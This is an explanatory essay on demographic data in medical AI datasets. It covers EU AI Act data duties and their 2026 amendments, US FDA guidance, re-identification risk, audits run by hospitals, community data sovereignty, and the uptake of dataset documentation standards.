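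Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page), a company that supplies a high-risk system will need data management practices that cover where its data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. It will have to examine the data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and identify gaps that prevent it from complying with the law. The datasets must be "sufficiently representative", as complete and free of errors as possible, and suited to the people and places the system is intended for.

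A company that tested a diabetes classifier only on the Pima file would struggle to argue that the data represented patients across Europe. If it used the Wisconsin file, it would have to address the lack of age and race data. If it used an untraceable Kaggle table, it would fail at the start because it couldn't say where the data came from.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't list the attributes a dataset must record, set a minimum number of patients per group, or require companies to publish results for each group. The duty falls on the company that supplies the system, so someone who only uploads a dataset has no obligation under it. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. That exemption presumably covers most papers on the Wisconsin and Pima data.

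In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the necessary technical standards weren't ready. The duties will now apply to a list of sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. A system already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a deadline of August 2030. A company that starts selling a diagnostic classifier in early 2028 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid Article 10 for years.

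The European Commission has proposed revising medical device law to move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's annex. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to these products by default, though the Commission could bring specific ones back. Manufacturers would avoid an automatic second assessment under the AI Act. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a 2026 progress report by the Council of the EU.

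Even if that reform fails, the Commission can limit Article 10 and several other duties wherever device law already gives equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

### Using ethnicity data to look for bias

European anti-discrimination law gives companies a reason to compare ethnic groups in audits, but data protection law restricts the use of ethnicity data. Article 10(5), the AI Act's first answer to this problem, let suppliers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum (2024) analysed this provision in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*.

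The July 2026 regulation replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to suppliers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, such as hospitals. It covers all "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin and health but not age or sex. An organisation that relies on it must meet six conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work.
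- Technical measures limit reuse and protect patients' identities.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation keeps records of it.
- No other party receives or sees the sensitive data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed them.

In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such uses be strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text largely follows that recommendation.

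Article 4a makes private audits easier but doesn't help anyone publish a labelled dataset. A hospital that relied on it to compare ethnic groups couldn't pass the patients' ethnicity to an outside auditor or put it online. The permission is also of little use to a hospital that has never recorded ethnicity.

If medical devices moved to the other part of the annex, only a few articles of the AI Act would apply to high-risk devices, and Article 4a isn't one of them. Read literally, the reform would remove both the duty to look for bias and the permission to use ethnicity data. Lawmakers could still fix this before the reform passes.

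### What US regulators expect

US device regulation relies more on recommendations. Arora and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the FDA asks manufacturers for any available demographic information about their data but doesn't require any particular level of representation. In 2021, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles for machine learning, one of which is that datasets should represent the intended patients.

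In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI devices report performance for subgroups as well as overall. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, but the agency's reviewers can ask for a missing analysis before they authorise a device. The public may never see the results, because the published summaries often leave them out.

A separate federal rule, published in 2024, required developers of certified health-record software to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supplied, including how well the training data represented different demographic groups. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on developers, so they may no longer be in force.

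### The risk of identifying patients

The most common reason to withhold demographic data is that they can identify people. Suppose a hospital publishes 1,000 records, each with the patient's five-year age band, sex, ethnic group and month of visit. With 15 age bands, two sexes, seven ethnic groups and 12 months, there are

$$15 \times 2 \times 7 \times 12 = 2520$$

possible combinations. That is more than the number of patients, so many will be the only person with theirs. A neighbour who knows these four facts about one of them could find the right row and read the diagnosis.

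The hospital could remove the month and use only three age groups. That leaves 42 combinations, with an average of about 24 patients each. But an ethnic group that makes up 0.5% of the patients has only five people spread over six combinations of age and sex, so most of those people are still easy to single out. Making the data less detailed protects large groups much better than small ones, which are often the ones that most need an audit.

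STANDING Together suggests that dataset makers publish only totals when individual labels would put people at risk. But an auditor can rarely learn anything useful about a small group from totals alone.

Controlled access lets a dataset keep labels for individual patients. To use the MIMIC chest X-rays, researchers must complete a research ethics course and sign an agreement not to identify patients or share the data. Several of the most informative audits comparing racial groups have used MIMIC despite these requirements.

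The controls slow down students and small teams, and they rely on people keeping their word. The copy of MIMIC's X-rays on Hugging Face suggests that signed agreements don't always stop people from reposting the data.

### Misuse and disputed categories

Data can also harm people whom nobody has identified. An insurer could use a published difference in disease rates to charge members of a community more, or a commentator could present the difference as proof that the community is biologically inferior. Identification can be far more dangerous in some countries than in others. Alderman and colleagues give the example of sexual orientation, which can lead to imprisonment or execution in some places.

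A data agreement can restrict research to approved purposes, and the organisation that holds the data can cut off anyone who breaks it. But the agreement can't control how readers interpret a published result. STANDING Together addresses interpretation by asking users to justify any use of race in a classifier, because many links between race and disease are better explained by deprivation and discrimination.

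Withholding race also protects people less than it appears to. Gichoya and colleagues showed that software can often recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, so someone who wanted to sort images by race could do so without the race column. An auditor without that column would have less reliable race labels. The argument for withholding is stronger for attributes that software can't easily infer from the rest of the record.

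Some people object to the demographic categories themselves. A form that offers only "male" and "female" leaves out some patients, and broad racial categories can suggest that people within each one are biologically alike. Collecting such labels for audits may make the categories seem more natural than they are.

Hospitals can reduce this problem by keeping patients' original answers. An auditor can merge "Vietnamese" and "Filipino" into "Asian", but can't separate patients whom a clerk recorded only as "Asian". Patients should also be free to give several answers or none. Where skin tone is the relevant variable, hospitals could record that instead of race.

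These measures don't resolve the disagreement about whether medicine should sort people by race. But an audit needs race labels only to compare the classifier's results across groups, and doesn't require the classifier to use them.

### Audits by the hospital that holds the data

An auditor can often learn what they need without receiving any patient records. Instead of the hospital sending its data to the auditor, the auditor sends the classifier to the hospital:

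1. The auditor and the hospital agree on the groups, the decision threshold and the smallest group for which they will report results.
2. The hospital runs the classifier on its own patients.
3. Hospital staff compare the results with the recorded diagnoses for each group.
4. The hospital publishes the number of diseased patients found and missed, and the number of healthy patients correctly and wrongly classified.

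Even totals can reveal information about individuals. Suppose a hospital reports that a classifier found 30 of 40 diseased patients in a group. A week later, after adding one patient, it reports 30 of 41. Anyone who knows who was added can infer that this person has the disease and that the classifier missed it.

The hospital can prevent this by limiting how often it reports and by suppressing results for very small groups. If a classifier finds nine of ten diseased patients, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 0.60 to 0.98, so suppressing results for groups of ten or fewer would rarely hide a clear answer. Several hospitals could pool their counts to get a publishable result.

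This kind of audit suits the EU's rules on sensitive data because the labels stay in the hospital. It became easier to justify in July 2026, when the permission to use such data expanded to include organisations that use AI as well as companies that supply it.

The main weakness of having a hospital run the audit on data it withholds is that outsiders have to trust the hospital. Its staff may have chosen the classifier and may not want to report that it fails some of their patients. They could also make honest mistakes that nobody outside can detect. Zech and colleagues discovered that one department's X-rays had black and white reversed only by looking at the images, which an outside auditor couldn't do if the hospital withheld them.

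An auditor could test the process by sending the hospital a second, deliberately flawed classifier, such as one that gives random results for patients over 75. If the hospital's report doesn't show lower accuracy for those patients, something is wrong with the audit. The hospital could also let an independent team inspect the records on site. Both checks take time, and a small hospital may not have the staff for either.

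### Community approval

De-identification protects individuals, but a community may object to research even when nobody can identify its members. STANDING Together asks dataset makers to describe how they respect "data sovereignty", the idea that a community should be able to govern data about its people. It mentions two frameworks developed mainly for Indigenous data, CARE (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) and OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession).

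These frameworks change who makes decisions about the data. Under OCAP, the community would have a say in whether data are published, where they are kept and who can use them, even when a hospital has removed names and dates and may conclude that it can publish freely. The Gila River Indian Community already requires permits for medical research on its reservation.

A community can approve an audit without releasing its data, for example by having its own health staff run the classifier and decide whether to publish the results. It can also refuse the audit. Patients might then be diagnosed with a classifier that nobody has tested on people like them, and no one should assume that it works for them. A community that controls its own clinics can decline to use the classifier until someone has tested it on terms the community accepts.

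Approval is harder to arrange for groups with no government of their own. Nobody can speak for all the Black patients at an American hospital, or for all its patients over 80. STANDING Together suggests involving patient panels and advisory boards, whose members can comment on categories and likely harms. A panel can improve a project, but its agreement doesn't amount to consent from everyone in the dataset.

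All of this works best before publication. Once thousands of people have downloaded a table, neither a hospital nor a community can recall it.

### Whether standards have changed practice

The evidence so far suggests that publishing a standard isn't enough. Two templates for describing datasets, Datasheets for Datasets and the Dataset Nutrition Label, appeared in 2018, before the pandemic. Yet fewer than a quarter of the COVID-19 datasets reviewed recorded patients' sex. Many of their creators were working in a hurry, so this was a hard test, but it's difficult to see much effect from either template.

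It's too early to judge STANDING Together in the same way. Most of the surveys of public datasets cover data released before the recommendations came out in December 2024. The FDA's public summaries included race and ethnicity more often in 2024 than before, but that was too soon for the final recommendations to have caused the improvement.

There are some signs of voluntary uptake. In November 2025, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) launched ATLAS, a free website where developers describe imaging datasets and AI models in a standard format. RSNA reports that the site now has more than 230 descriptions across 31 subspecialties. That figure combines models and datasets and doesn't show how many of the descriptions include patients' age, sex or race.

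A complete description can also confirm that a gap is permanent. According to the RSNA entry for RadImageNet, a large collection of medical images, no link was made available between the patients, the organisation that provided the data and the one that received them. This protected patients' privacy, but it also means that users probably can't match the images to hospital records to add a missing attribute.

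Datasets seem to be better documented when repositories require documentation than when they only invite it. PhysioNet's editors can return a dataset that lacks the expected metadata, while Kaggle has given its top usability score to poorly documented datasets. The TRAM-AI pilot fits this pattern. Most of its ten datasets met the items on privacy, which hospitals and repositories commonly enforce, but few met the technical items. However, PhysioNet also attracts more experienced researchers than Kaggle does, so its editors may not be the only reason its datasets are better documented.

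A repository could test the effects of requiring demographic data by introducing the requirement in stages. At first, it could require half of its new contributors to report age, sex and race, or give a reason for leaving them out, and only recommend this to the rest. After a year, it could compare how many datasets in each half had usable demographic labels and how many contributors had gone elsewhere to avoid the extra work.
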